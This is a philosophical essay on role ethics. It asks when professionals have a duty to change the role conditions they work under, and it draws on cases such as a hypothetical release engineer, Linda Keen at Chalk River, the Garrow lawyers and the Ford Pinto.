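# When professionals should try to change the roles they hold

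## Roles, role duties and ideal duties

Role ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that studies how a person's position in an institution changes what that person ought to do. Much of it concerns the choice between obeying a role and disobeying it. But sometimes a job's deadlines, rules or incentives stop people doing what anyone in that job ought to do, and the people in it sometimes have a little power to get these conditions changed. A less familiar question is whether they have a duty to use that power.

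In an invented case, a release engineer at a software company must sign off each new version of a product five working days after the developers finish it, and her signature releases it to customers. The full safety tests take fifteen working days. She may run any tests she likes in the time she has and reject a version if she finds a fault, but the company does not accept unfinished tests as a reason for delay. So whenever she signs, ten working days of testing remain.

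Her *role* is her position in the company, with the expectations and sanctions that apply to whoever holds it. These go beyond the job description. The philosopher Stephanie Collins, in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, includes informal norms, such as a habit of cost-cutting, and the expectations of outsiders such as customers. If everyone at the company knows that fussy release engineers do not get promoted, that is part of the role too, even if it is unwritten.

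Her *role duty* is what the company's rules and expectations require of her as the role now stands, which is to sign on day five. Her *ideal duty* is what she ought to do if the company arranged the role as its purpose and morality require, which is presumably to sign once the full tests have run and the version has passed. *Role conditions* are the features of the role that someone could alter, namely its mandate, authority, time, information, incentives and protection from reprisal. Here they include the deadline, whether she can hold back a release on her own authority, and whether a late version costs her a bonus. Somebody chose these conditions or let them develop. Cribb argues in *Professional ethics* that responsibility for the ethics of a profession lies partly with the people who construct its roles.

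An ideal duty is what a role would ideally require, not guidance on what to do under its current requirements. While the Friday deadline holds, the best she can do may be to run the most important tests first and record which ones she skipped. Collins defines a conflict between role and morality as one between the demands that others impose on a person and either the demands they would ideally impose or the demands she would follow if she responded well to the system's failings. It helps to distinguish these two standards, because someone can do the best that a badly arranged job allows and still have a complaint about the arrangement.

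### Purpose and morality

"Ideal duty" combines two standards that can give different answers. The first is the role's own purpose. Collins identifies what the organisation could not stop doing without becoming a different organisation, then asks what each post contributes to that. A bank's purpose is to provide satisfactory financial products and services, so a financial adviser's post exists to give customers sound advice. The second standard is what morality would require of anyone in that situation, whatever the post is for.

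The release engineer's deadline fails when measured by either the purpose of her role or morality. In *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, Russell (2025) uses Nick Naylor, the tobacco lobbyist in the film *Thank You for Smoking*, as a test case. Naylor's post exists to keep people smoking, and he serves that purpose when he wins over a hostile television audience, so his job conflicts seriously with morality but not with its own purpose. The release engineer would be in the same position if she had all fifteen days but the product was built to defraud its users.

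In November 2007 Canada's nuclear safety regulator kept the Chalk River reactor in Ontario shut because its cooling pumps lacked earthquake-safe emergency generators. The reactor was one of a few in the world that made medical isotopes, and within weeks hospitals were running short. Ministers pressed the regulator's president, Linda Keen, to approve a restart. She refused, saying that her mandate covered nuclear safety and did not let her consider isotopes. She estimated the risk of a major failure at one in a thousand, a thousand times what international standards allow. Parliament overruled her with emergency legislation, and the government later removed her as president.

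Suppose the ministers' wish had been a standing rule of Keen's office, requiring her to approve a restart whenever hospitals needed the isotopes. That rule would have conflicted with the purpose of a safety regulator. But if restarting was the better course on balance, as Russell assumes for the sake of argument, then anyone who thinks morality requires only the better course will see no conflict between the rule and morality. Russell still thinks Keen was right, because independent regulation loses its point if regulators weigh every consideration instead of keeping to their mandate. How far the two standards differ therefore depends on how a role changes its holder's moral reasons.

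Collins tries to close the gap by building moral limits into the purpose. Even a firm that exists to make a profit has a legitimate claim on its staff only within a wider system that rules out fraud and forgery, so avoiding fraud is part of every job in it. That seems right for ordinary companies, but it helps less in harder cases, because a generous enough description of a purpose will admit almost any moral demand. Collins's example is the chair of an apartment owners' assembly, who has to speak on whether the building should pay more for greener rubbish disposal. The chair has no particular reason to argue for the expensive option if the assembly's purpose is to satisfy the owners, but may have to if its purpose is to govern the building *responsibly*. The answer depends on including "responsibly" in the purpose, which the owners might well dispute. Collins accepts that organisations'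 purposes are often contestable, and also that some organisations, perhaps criminal ones, cannot respond to moral considerations at all. Collins doubts that anyone has a reason to perform a role in an organisation of that kind.

### Three kinds of conflict

Some roles forbid what is right, or what looks right to nearly everyone outside them. In 1973 Robert Garrow, charged with murder in New York State, told his lawyers, Frank Armani and Francis Belge, that he had killed two other teenagers and where he had hidden the bodies. The lawyers found the bodies but kept silent for months, because their profession's rules required them to keep a client's secrets. Meanwhile the police searched, and the victims' parents came to Armani to ask for information. Russell, who retells the case, is inclined to think the lawyers were obliged to keep silent, but calls it a hard case. A parent of one victim was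 horrified to learn that ethics classes present the two men as models.

Other roles require wrongdoing. Collins describes a financial adviser who can pass probation only by steering clients into high-risk investments that do not suit them. In a real scandal that broke in 2018, staff at Australia's largest banks went further, charging fees to dead customers and forging signatures. The Royal Commission that investigated blamed a culture of greed and dishonesty and rejected the idea that only a few individuals were at fault.

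The release engineer has a different problem. Her role allows her to test fully and doesn't require her to pass a version she knows to be faulty, but it doesn't give her enough time to do the testing. In other jobs, people lack the authority or information they need to do the right thing. A deadline is in a sense a prohibition on taking longer, but it differs from a profession's rule against disclosure. When a profession forbids disclosure, someone has considered it and decided against it, whereas the software company may well have set its release calendar without anyone ever deciding against full testing.

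That is why people easily miss this kind of conflict. Outsiders can find no bad rule to object to, and a manager can truthfully say that the company lets its engineers test as much as they like. When something goes wrong, it looks like one person's slip. The person in the job may not notice the conflict either. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, Dennis Gioia (2013) describes becoming Ford's recall coordinator in 1973. His job included spotting safety problems and making the first recommendation on recalls. He inherited about 100 active recall campaigns, more than half of them safety-related, and a colleague said that the office had time only to "put out the big fires and spit on the little ones". Reports that the Pinto, a small Ford, was burning after low-speed collisions reached him slowly and in small numbers, and he treated something as a problem only if it happened often or had a traceable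 cause. After seeing a burned-out car, he put the Pinto forward for a preliminary review, but then voted with everyone else against a recall. His office did not yet know that fuel tanks had ruptured in crash tests before the car went on sale.

Lack of time and information explains much of this, but not all. When the crash-test data later reached the office, Gioia again voted against a recall, because the Pinto appeared only slightly worse than its competitors. Early on, he had woken at night wondering whether he had missed something, but the worry soon faded.

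Andrew Jameton coined the term "moral distress" in 1984 for the distress of nurses who know the right thing to do but find that institutional constraints make it nearly impossible. Brown and Solbakk (2026), in *The moral significance of moral distress*, describe it as the collision of an "I must" with an "I can't". Gioia, by his own account, had stopped feeling the "I must". A lack of distress among staff is therefore poor evidence that their jobs are in order. Distress doesn't prove that something is wrong with a job either, because, as Brown and Solbakk point out, the moral conviction behind it may be mistaken, or the constraint may be less solid than it seems, as when people overestimate the risk of speaking up. The release engineer, for example, may never have asked for more time, or the developers may already run half of her tests before she sees the code.

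If her problem is real, though, it is probably easier to fix than the others. To free Armani and Belge, the legal profession would have had to weaken a rule of confidentiality that many lawyers regard as essential to a fair defence. To free the financial adviser, the bank would have to give up sales it wants. Her tests take fifteen days, but somebody chose the limit of five. Allowing ten more days may cost money, possibly a lot, but nobody would have to abandon a principle or a dishonest source of income. Brown and Solbakk observe that institutional constraints can in principle be remedied, whereas others come from being human, as when a clinician stands between a patient who wants to refuse treatment and a family begging for it to continue. *Moral Distress and Austerity* similarly holds that more resources would remove the ethical difficulties that austerity causes in hospitals but leave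 the rest.

### Professionals as employees

Whether the release engineer is a professional depends on the definition. Breakey and Sampford (2017), in *Employed Professionals' Ethical Responsibilities in Public Service and Private Enterprise*, reserve the word for occupations with recognised expertise and an organisation that sets standards of ethics and performance and controls who may join. Members owe their first duty to a public good such as health or justice, their second to the client and their third to the profession, and their own interests come last. *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering* uses only two criteria, mastery of a specialised body of knowledge and the ends to which people apply it. The release engineer easily meets this looser definition but may not meet the stricter one, since in some places anyone may work as an engineer without joining a professional body.

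This picture of a profession developed around people who worked alone or in small partnerships. A doctor in sole practice decides how long to spend with a patient, but an employed professional often can't make such decisions because the employer sets the targets and divides the work, sometimes so finely that nobody can say who is responsible for the result. Collins adds that in an organisation of more than about 150 people, no one can know what all the others are doing, so it is usually reasonable to trust the system and do what the role requires.

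The employer can also replace the professional. Breakey and Sampford recall that in the weeks before NATO bombed Serbian forces over Kosovo in 1999, the British foreign secretary, Robin Cook, told the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, that his lawyers thought the war would be illegal. She advised him to "get new lawyers", and the government soon found some. Breakey and Sampford conclude that the professional ethic should take priority in a profession's signature activities, such as advising on the law, and that elsewhere employees should look for a synthesis of that ethic and their employer's goals. This settles what the lawyer should write in the opinion, but not what to do about a post in which lawyers are replaced for giving honest opinions.

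The Pinto is the standard case in this debate, but the popular version of it is unreliable. By Gioia's account, Ford took the car from conception to production in about 25 months, against an industry average of 43, and held its designers to limits of 2,000 dollars and 2,000 pounds. Tooling was already well under way when crash tests showed fuel tanks rupturing in rear impacts at 31 miles an hour. Ford did not make a modification that would have cost 11 dollars a car. Gioia also repeats the famous story that Ford rejected the change after a memo set the cost of repairs against the value of the lives lost. The law professor Gary Schwartz refuted that story in 1991. As WardsAuto summarises his findings, the memo was written for regulators and concerned rollovers in American vehicles generally. *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005) also draws on Schwartz for the accident figures, which were 7.0 fatal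 accidents with fire a year per million Pintos and 7.3 for small cars as a group. For rear-end fires alone, another analysis put the Pinto somewhat above its rivals. These findings don't affect the schedule or the weight limit, which are what matter for the designers' position.

Many writers have said that the designers faced a clash between their role as employees and their profession as engineers. Gibson (2003), in *Contrasting Role Morality and Professional Morality*, disagrees, arguing that being an engineer is also a role, so the designers had two conflicting roles, as most workers regularly do. *Ethics and the organizational person* (1991) reaches the related conclusion that engineers have no greater duty to put public safety first than any other employee in a similar position.

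The two descriptions have different drawbacks. If the profession stands above the job, the designers know which should prevail, and they have a code and colleagues elsewhere to appeal to. But then a technician who sees the same test results and belongs to no profession seems to have little obligation to act, which is hard to believe. On Gibson's description, the technician has the same kind of problem as the engineer, but the description doesn't settle which role should prevail. Gibson's is more useful for the question of changing a role, because the answer doesn't depend on whether someone belongs to a profession. Gibson also suggests analysing such choices by asking how much power each person has to change things. The designers could not lengthen the schedule by being better engineers, because that required someone with authority over it.

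### Four responses

The release engineer has four options, some of which she can combine. She can comply and sign on day five. Collins thinks there is a strong moral presumption in favour of doing what one's organisation asks, and that overriding it is often hubris, so complying need not be cowardly. She can also break the rule and withhold her signature until day fifteen, or she can leave. Finally, she can try to change the role, for example by asking for a longer deadline or for the authority to delay a release when tests are unfinished.

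Only the last of these is an attempt to change the deadline. If she complies, the next version will have the same five-day deadline. If she breaks the rule, she protects the customers of one version, at some risk to herself, and has to break it again next time. If she resigns, her successor inherits the problem and may know less about it than she does.

That makes changing the role attractive, but it doesn't show that she has a duty to try. She did not set the deadline, and designing jobs is the work of other people, who have the authority she lacks. Asking may hurt her and achieve nothing. But she is the person who knows what the untested ten days contain, and she signs every release. Collins holds that someone in her position is obliged to challenge the demands on her, and that this obligation comes from the role itself. If that is right, an engineer who always signs on time and never mentions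 the fifteen days is failing at her job, although she has done everything the company asked.

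## How a role changes what a person ought to do

How much the release engineer needs her deadline changed depends partly on how strictly it binds her now. If the deadline is one consideration among many, she can override it whenever the risk to customers is great enough. If it settles what she ought to do, she has to sign on day five, and she can protect customers only by getting the deadline changed. Russell compares three accounts of how a role affects what the person in it ought to do, called balancing, shielding and filtering, and defends filtering.

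### Balancing and shielding

On the balancing model, a role gives its holder some reasons that other people don't have, which she weighs against all her other reasons. The release engineer has a reason to sign on day five, since the company is counting on it and she took the job. She also has a reason to wait, since a fault nobody has tested for could hurt somebody. She should do whatever the stronger reasons support, even if that means breaking a rule of the job.

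David Luban, who writes on legal ethics, has stated the model most explicitly. He argues that a role's reasons get their weight from the institution behind it, so a lawyer considering breaking a professional rule should ask whether the damage to the institution's mission would outweigh the good she would do. Applbaum (2000), in *Ethics for Adversaries*, doubts that a role's reasons are often strong enough to prevail. On this view, a role may oblige people to do things that were previously optional, but it ordinarily can't make a wrong permissible.

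On the shielding model, a legitimate role has its own moral code, and reasons outside that code have no bearing on what its holder ought to do while acting in the role. Those reasons still bear on whether the role should exist and what its rules should be. Tim Dare, who defends a view of this kind for lawyers, calls it the indirect approach because ordinary morality justifies the rules and the rules govern conduct.

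Michael Quinlan, a senior British civil servant, used an example to show how roles change what people ought to say. If asked whether the prime minister is doing a good job, a cabinet minister has to say yes, an opposition frontbencher has to say no, and a civil servant has to decline to answer. Only a journalist can say what he thinks, but Quinlan thought it silly to conclude that this makes journalists more moral than the others.

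Balancing makes it hard to see what roles are for. Luban's critics complain that the lawyer he describes ends up thinking like a private person who happens to have a law degree. Hardly anyone, by contrast, can accept shielding without exceptions. Quinlan himself said that no role overrides basic requirements such as honesty and not hurting people needlessly. Milton Friedman, who thought that managers should pursue profit, added that they should do so within "ethical custom". But if a role's rules displace all outside reasons, it is unclear why these requirements should still apply.

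### Reasons for setting reasons aside

The filtering model builds on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of exclusionary reasons. A *first-order reason* counts directly for or against doing something, as rain is a reason to take an umbrella. A *second-order reason* is a reason for or against acting on other reasons. An *exclusionary reason* is a second-order reason not to act on certain other reasons, even strong ones.

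In Raz's example, a commanding officer orders a soldier, Jeremy, to appropriate a tradesman's van. A friend urges Jeremy to disobey and gives weighty reasons. Jeremy admits that his friend may be right but thinks it makes no difference, because it isn't a subordinate's job to decide what is best. His reply makes sense if the order is both a first-order reason to take the van and a reason not to act on his friend's reasons. If it were only a first-order reason, the reply would be confused, because Jeremy would have to weigh the order against his friend's reasons. The exclusion has a limited *scope*, though. If the officer ordered him to torture the tradesman, Jeremy should refuse, because an order to a soldier doesn't exclude the reasons against torture.

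Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, compares orders with requests and threats to show how orders differ. A friend's request or a threat gives someone a new reason to act but leaves her free to weigh it against her reasons for refusing, even if she later says the threat left her no choice. On Raz's account, an order from a legitimate authority takes away some of that freedom.

Raz calls the resulting combination a protected reason, which Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, defines as a first-order reason to do something together with a reason not to be guided by certain other reasons in *failing* to do it. Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for lunch, and a neighbour then invites her to a delicious brunch. The brunch is a good reason to skip lunch, but the promise excludes it. The promise may still give way if an elderly relative urgently needs help. There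 is also nothing wrong with her going to the lunch because she expects to enjoy it, since the exclusion covers only reasons for *not* going.

When a promise excludes some reasons from a decision, those reasons keep their force, and a person who rightly sets them aside still loses something. Heuer describes a parent who has promised to choose a school on the child's interests alone. If the best school is expensive and far away, the parent should choose it, but the fees and the commute remain burdens that the parent has reason to avoid.

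Sometimes people may ignore a reason but don't have to. Raz calls this an *exclusionary permission* and uses it to explain rights such as free expression. A person may publish a foolish opinion without first showing that the world will be better for it, though she isn't required to publish it.

On the filtering model, a role supplies first-order reasons and also filters, some compulsory and some optional, that exclude certain reasons from consideration. The person then weighs the reasons that remain. The release engineer's job fits this model. If the company's rule about unfinished tests binds her, she should weigh a fault she has found but not the ten missing days of testing. Joseph Heath's theory of business ethics has the same structure. In his view, managers may ignore the hardship their price cuts cause a family-run competitor, but they may not collude with rivals to keep prices high,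 because the purpose of a market is efficiency and collusion defeats that purpose.

For Russell, a role can exclude reasons only if it is *legitimate*, which is different from being well justified. Justification comes in degrees, so the fairer or more useful a role is, the heavier the first-order reasons for following its rules. Legitimacy is a threshold, and a role that meets it has a moral claim on its holder even if its rules could be better, much as a tax law can bind people who correctly think Parliament set the rates badly. If a role falls below the threshold, its holder has only first-order reasons to weigh, and is therefore balancing reasons rather than filtering them. Russell sets the threshold low enough for most existing institutions to pass, but admits that some political philosophers set it so high that perhaps none do. On their view, the rest of the argument applies to rather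 few jobs.

Some philosophers doubt that there are any exclusionary reasons. *The Curious Case of Exclusionary Reasons* argues that exclusion in a strong sense is extremely hard to find, and that in any weaker sense it is indistinguishable from weight. Himma (2024), in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that nobody needs them in deliberation. Jeremy's case doesn't refute these critics. As Russell concedes, a defender of balancing can say that the reasons against torture are too heavy for any order to outweigh, and a defender of shielding can say that the laws of war are part of a soldier's role. A better test would be someone who was right to act against the better first-order reasons, as Linda Keen may have been.

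### Chalk River

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the state-owned company that operated the reactor, shut it down in November 2007 for routine maintenance, so strictly speaking Keen's regulator did not close it. According to the Federal Court's *Reasons for Judgment and Judgment* (2009), the licence required emergency power for two cooling pumps, and during the shutdown it emerged that neither pump had it. AECL proposed restarting with one pump connected. The regulator's staff replied that this needed a licence amendment, with a hearing and an adequate safety case. AECL dropped the idea, then revived it on 7 December. The next day Gary Lunn, the minister of natural resources, asked Keen for an immediate hearing to approve a restart. Keen offered to hold one quickly once AECL applied, and AECL said it could send the information by 13 December.

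On 10 December the cabinet used its power to give the regulator binding directions on broad policy. The Governor General in Council's *Directive to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission Regarding the Health of Canadians* (2007) requires the regulator to take into account the health of patients who depend on substances made in reactors. Keen received it at eleven the next morning. That afternoon the government introduced a bill to let the reactor run for 120 days regardless of its licence conditions on the pumps. The bill became law on the 12th, and the reactor restarted on the 16th. A month later the cabinet removed Keen as president, saying she had failed to take the necessary initiative or show the leadership it expected.

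On the balancing model, Keen should have asked whether the isotope shortage was worse than the risk of restarting. People still dispute the size of that risk. In testimony to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Natural Resources (*Evidence*, 2008), Keen estimated it at one in a thousand for a reactor with neither pump connected. AECL (2008) replied the same day that the international standard she had cited did not exist and that a severe earthquake at the site, assumed to happen once in 1,000 years, would not be enough to cause an accident. It said the grid and the backup diesel and battery supplies would also have to fail, and the staff would have to do nothing for about an hour. Even then, AECL said, members of the public would receive less than half the radiation of a common heart procedure.

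AECL had been running the reactor in breach of its licence, so it had a strong motive to play down the danger. But it connected one of the pumps on 14 December, two days before the restart, so Keen's figure doesn't describe the risk Canadians faced after the restart. The case for restarting was probably stronger than her figure suggests.

If restarting the reactor was better on balance, as Russell supposes, then the balancing model implies that Keen should have approved it and was wrong even to think that isotopes were outside her concern. Russell regards this as a serious objection to the model. A defender of balancing could answer that a regulator who gives way once invites pressure every time, and that this harm should be weighed too. That is a fair answer, but whether Keen should have approved the restart then depends on how much pressure one exception would have invited. Keen's reasoning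 didn't depend on this, since she held that elected representatives should choose between the two interests.

On both shielding and filtering, Keen was right to keep to her mandate. Filtering also explains why her position was uncomfortable, since the isotopes she had to leave out were still a strong reason to restart. Russell adds that the conclusion might have been different if lawmakers had been unable to react quickly, because the division of labour works only when someone else weighs what the regulator leaves out.

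Russell's defence leaves out the directive, which is an important omission. Keen told the committee that the directive proved her point, since the cabinet would not have needed to add isotopes to her mandate if they had been there already. But once the directive bound her, isotopes were no longer excluded. In a letter threatening to remove her, Lunn blamed the regulator for not changing its approach in response to the directive. That complaint seems weak, since the bill overtook the directive within hours.

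Keen's role conditions were defective, whatever one thinks of the isotope dispute. Her job was to ignore ministers' wishes in licensing decisions, yet those ministers could dismiss her for it. As a member of the commission she held office during good behaviour, so the cabinet needed cause to remove her. But she held the presidency at the government's pleasure, so the court upheld her removal without any proof of misconduct (Chase, 2009, *Ottawa's ouster of nuclear watchdog lawful, court rules*).

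### The lawyers and the lobbyist

Armani and Belge, the lawyers who kept Garrow's secret, are harder to defend. Luban believes that balancing vindicates them, because criminal defence matters greatly and depends on loyalty to the client. Critics doubt that balancing favours the lawyers, who could have sent the police an anonymous tip. Garrow might never have traced it to them, and even if he had, public faith in lawyers' confidentiality would very likely have survived one breach. Critics weigh these risks against the interests of parents who still hoped to find their children. Luban later proposed treating role obligations as presumptions that only particularly strong reasons can defeat, which brings him somewhat closer to his opponents.

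On the shielding view, the two men did right and nothing is left to discuss. On the filtering view, they may also have done right, but the parents' grief kept its full force as a reason, which helps explain why Armani felt torn. Russell thinks the case was hard because nobody could be sure of the filter's limits. The professional code of the time was confusing, and a reasonable lawyer might have thought that two hidden bodies were an exception. The current American rules are clearer. They permit disclosure on only a few grounds, such as preventing a reasonably certain death, and Garrow's victims were already dead. Russell is sure that the case influenced the drafting of these rules. If so, the profession considered the parents' complaint and decided to keep the exclusion.

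The lawyers also found some freedom to act within their role. They hinted to prosecutors that they could help with two unsolved murders in return for a lighter sentence. When that failed, they advised an insanity plea, and Garrow admitted all the killings under cross-examination to support it. The jury convicted him anyway, but the truth came out without the lawyers breaching his confidence. Russell rightly admires this, though the parents had to wait months for the truth.

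Balancing and shielding both give answers that are too simple in the case of Nick Naylor, the tobacco lobbyist. Balancing implies that he should resign or deliberately do his job badly, because keeping people smoking has almost nothing in its favor. Shielding implies that he is beyond criticism as long as he follows the rules. Russell wants an answer in between. Lobbying for a legal business is a legitimate occupation in a market democracy, so the role should make some difference to how people judge him.

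Russell reaches this conclusion through exclusionary permissions, which allow a person to disregard certain reasons but don't require it. Keen was required to leave isotopes out of consideration. Naylor has a mandate to speak for tobacco companies but decides for himself how to do it, so when he persuades a state legislature not to put poison labels on cigarette packets, he is choosing to ignore the harm. He may be within his rights, but he can still be criticized for using them that way, just as someone who says obnoxious things can't answer the complaint by citing free speech.

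This seems right about the tricks that Naylor plays on television. It is less convincing about the job as a whole, because a lobbyist who gave much weight to the harm of smoking would soon lose the job. If someone can't decline a permission without being dismissed, it is close to a requirement. To find out how much discretion somebody has, one therefore has to look at what happened to the last person who used it, as well as at the job description.

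### The executioner of Paris

Applbaum's test case for defences of this kind is Charles-Henri Sanson, whom Louis XVI appointed executioner of Paris. Sanson served the old regime for years. When the Revolution came, he became Citizen Sanson, executed the king, and then guillotined the members of each defeated faction with the same professional detachment. Applbaum thinks the arguments in his defence are strikingly like those that modern lawyers, officials and executives make for themselves.

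One such argument relies on redescribing the act. On this view, Sanson carried out sentences rather than killing people, a lawyer who leads a jury to believe something false is engaged in zealous advocacy, and a company that breaks a promise has merely failed to perform a contract. If the practice supplies the only correct description of the act, then nobody can ask how a role makes permissible what would otherwise be wrong, because the act cannot be correctly described apart from the practice.

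Applbaum answers that the old descriptions remain true alongside the new ones. Carrying out a death sentence is one way of killing a person, and zealous advocacy may be one way of deceiving a jury. Since an act can fit several descriptions at once, people can judge it under any of them, and giving a wrong act a professional name doesn't stop it being wrong. Redescribing the actor, by saying that Sanson's office did the killing rather than Sanson himself, fails for the same reason.

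Applbaum also distinguishes the people who write a role's rules from those who act on them. A legislature may be right to allow a harsh courtroom tactic, and lawyers may still be wrong to use it, because allowing something is a different act from doing it. The good of a whole system also doesn't automatically give each person in it a reason to play the part it needs. For example, conflicting beliefs may be good for public debate, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to adopt a false one.

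The best reply is to grant that Sanson killed people, without redescribing what he did, and ask who was entitled to decide whether they should die. A prison officer may have to lock up a woman who was convicted in a fair trial but who he believes is innocent. "Locking up an innocent woman" may be a true description of what he is doing, but most people would still say that he shouldn't let her go on his own judgment, because a court has examined the evidence carefully and he has not. The sixteenth-century theologian Francisco de Vitoria took the contrary view about soldiers. He thought they must refuse to fight in a patently unjust war because nobody may kill the innocent on any authority. Estlund, who has written on soldiers' orders, thinks Vitoria was wrong.

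This reply works, if at all, only where somebody with authority has considered the reasons that the role leaves out. It helps Keen, because Parliament considered the isotopes, but not Sanson during the Terror, when the courts often examined very little. As far as anyone knows, nobody in the release engineer's company has ever considered the missing ten days of testing. She therefore has a weaker excuse than Keen for leaving them out of her decision, and more reason to raise them with someone.

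### Changing the filter

The three models have different implications for a person who thinks her role is badly arranged. On the balancing model, asking for a new rule is one more action to weigh, with its own drawbacks and chance of success. It may not be very urgent, since she can already break the old rule whenever the balance favours it. She would want the change mainly to avoid punishment or to help whoever has the job next.

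On the shielding view, a role holder has to follow the rules as they are, and can properly act on an outside reason only by seeking reform. Russell notes that she may join in calls for better rules. The difficulty is that if outside reasons can't make it wrong for the engineer to sign on day five, they also can't make it wrong for her, while she is acting in her role, never to mention that the tests take fifteen days. She would have a duty to speak only if a rule of the job required it or if she had that duty simply as a citizen.

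Filtering leaves more room for trying to change a role, because a reason that can't justify refusing to sign may still justify doing something else. It also allows for a role that is legitimate but poorly justified, which its holder should comply with and might well want to improve. She should first check that the role requires her to ignore the reason in question. If the company merely allows its engineer to ignore unfinished tests, she can stop ignoring them without getting any rule changed.

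This use of filtering assumes that a filter can exclude a reason from decisions made in the role without excluding it from the question of whether the role should have that filter. Heuer's definition supports this assumption. It rules out being guided by certain reasons in failing to do the required act, and an engineer who signs on day five and then asks for a longer deadline has done the required act. Heuer also quotes Raz as saying that a person may think about excluded reasons as long as he doesn't base his action on them. Yuan (2023), in *The Exclusionary Power of Political Directives*, argues that a legitimate directive excludes all the reasons bearing on whether it is justified. That could seem to threaten this assumption, but Yuan limits the exclusion to the actions that the directive requires.

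In the Chalk River case, Keen kept isotopes out of her licensing decision, but she didn't have to pretend that they were unimportant. She told the committee that Canadians should not have to choose between nuclear safety and isotopes, and before her removal she had started a study of the affair that the regulator hoped would contribute to a wider government review. The cabinet had authority over her mandate, and it would have been absurd for ministers to ignore isotopes when deciding whether she should keep leaving them out of her decisions. That doesn't mean the ministers decided well. At a later committee hearing recorded by openparliament.ca, a member complained that the directive, which remains in force, had given the regulator a "dual mandate" without any debate.

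The assumption looks weaker on a rival reading of exclusion. Hatzistavrou (2012), in *Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons*, distinguishes the view that exclusionary reasons forbid people to be motivated by certain reasons from the view that they forbid people to consider those reasons. On the second view, the engineer could hardly examine her own deadline, at least during working hours. But that view makes roles dangerous, because Jeremy has to consider what an order involves to notice that torture lies outside its scope. Similarly, someone who never thinks about what her role leaves out can't tell when she has left out too much.

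A more serious limitation is that some roles also restrict efforts at reform. Quinlan's civil servant may not give his opinion of the prime minister in public, and a judge who campaigned against a law while applying it would worry the people in her court. Such roles add a second filter, on public advocacy, which needs its own justification. A rule against raising a problem privately with one's superiors would be much harder to justify, because it would deprive them of information they need to judge whether the original filter is any good. So the assumption holds as a presumption and supports a permission to ask for change, but further argument is needed to establish a duty to do so.

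It also matters how the engineer asks for more time. If she withholds her signature until she gets it, she is failing to do the required act because the tests are unfinished, which the rule excludes. Calling this a proposal for reform doesn't change that, and Applbaum's point about redescription applies to her as much as to Sanson. She may still be right to withhold her signature, but she would have to defend it as disobedience. Russell thinks that disobedience in a role, like civil disobedience, has to meet strict conditions, and that breaking a legitimate rule remains in one way wrong even when it is justified.

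## Why a conflict of duties may call for removing its cause

The release engineer may ask for a longer deadline even while the present one binds her. A further argument is needed to show that she *must* ask, and several philosophers find one in the conflict itself. If a person can't meet two duties together, and people could change what prevents it, then perhaps somebody ought to change it. The arguments differ mostly over who should do so.

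### Dilemmas and consistent rules

In "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980), the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that a conflict of duties may call for removing its cause. She rejected the belief that a moral dilemma reveals a mistake in the moral code that produced it. People who hold that belief argue as follows. Suppose a woman ought to do A and ought to do B, but can't do both. If she ought to do each, she ought to do both, and if "ought" implies "can", she can do both. But she can't, so one of the duties was never real.

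Marcus answered with a card game. Two players turn up one card each, and two rules decide who takes the trick. Black beats red, and high beats low. When a red ace meets a black two, the ace wins under one rule and the two wins under the other. The players can't follow both rules, but the rules don't contradict each other, because the cards could have been dealt so that no such pair came up. Marcus proposed that a set of rules is consistent if there are possible circumstances in which people could obey all of them. A moral code can therefore be consistent and still leave someone with duties they can't all meet, and the fault then lies in the circumstances.

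Ranking the duties would not prevent every dilemma either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* considers ranking precepts so that the higher always prevails over the lower, but objects that such an ordering isn't credible. Keeping a promise sometimes matters more than preventing a harm, and sometimes less. Marcus also described a rescuer who can save only one of two identical twins. Both duties come from the same precept, so ranking precepts can't settle which twin to save.

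If both duties are real, the one that goes unmet keeps its claim, and the person has something to regret whichever she chooses. 3:16 AM's *Ruth Barcan Marcus and Modality (7)* concludes that people with serious commitments face an irresolvable tragedy, while granting that this may go further than Marcus did. Marcus herself drew a more practical conclusion. Regret gives people a reason to avoid such predicaments in future, and they have some control over their lives and institutions, so they ought to arrange both to keep conflicts of duty to a minimum. With O standing for "one ought to", the principle is:

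If O(A) and O(B), then O(make it possible to do both A and B).

The duty to remove the cause of a conflict of duties is a second-order principle, a duty about other duties. 3:16 AM's *Ruth Barcan Marcus and Modality (2)* describes Marcus's interest in stacking "oughts" this way, and explains a double "ought" as a duty to see to it that one does what one ought.

For the release engineer, A is signing on day five, as she agreed when she took the job. B is withholding software from customers until she has tested it properly. Under the principle, she should make it possible to do both. A longer deadline would do that, and so would faster tests or arranging to start testing while the developers are still working. She could probably begin on the faster tests without anyone's permission.

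Some philosophers deny that moral dilemmas exist. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) counts a situation as a genuine dilemma only if a person will do wrong whatever she does. Being unable to find out which option is right isn't enough. If there are no dilemmas in this sense, the engineer has some blameless option on day five. But Marcus's principle can also apply to weaker conflicts. Philosophers call a duty *pro tanto* if other duties can outweigh it but breaking it is regrettable even then. Someone who can keep only one of two promises is right to keep the more important one, but she still lets somebody down, so the conflict is worth preventing.

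Marcus put the main "ought" in front of the whole principle: one ought to act so that, *if* one ought to do A and ought to do B, one can do both. A person can comply by never letting both duties arise, for example by making only one promise for Saturday afternoon. An engineer who turns the job down or resigns also complies, so on this reading the principle doesn't favour changing a role over avoiding or leaving it.

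The absence of conflict also can't be all that matters, since preventing a conflict may do too much harm, as weakening lawyers' confidentiality might have done in the Garrow case. When Marcus says that we ought to arrange our institutions better, "we" includes many people. The engineer, for example, has a good deal of control over her own life but very little over the release calendar.

### Rawls and just arrangements

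In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argues that everyone has a duty to support and comply with just institutions that apply to them, and to help establish just arrangements that don't yet exist, at least when they can do so without sacrificing too much. He called this a *natural* duty because it doesn't depend on a promise, a contract or a job. Applied to a role, the argument would be that a job which makes its holder fail the people she serves is an unjust arrangement, so she ought to help change it if she can do so without sacrificing too much.

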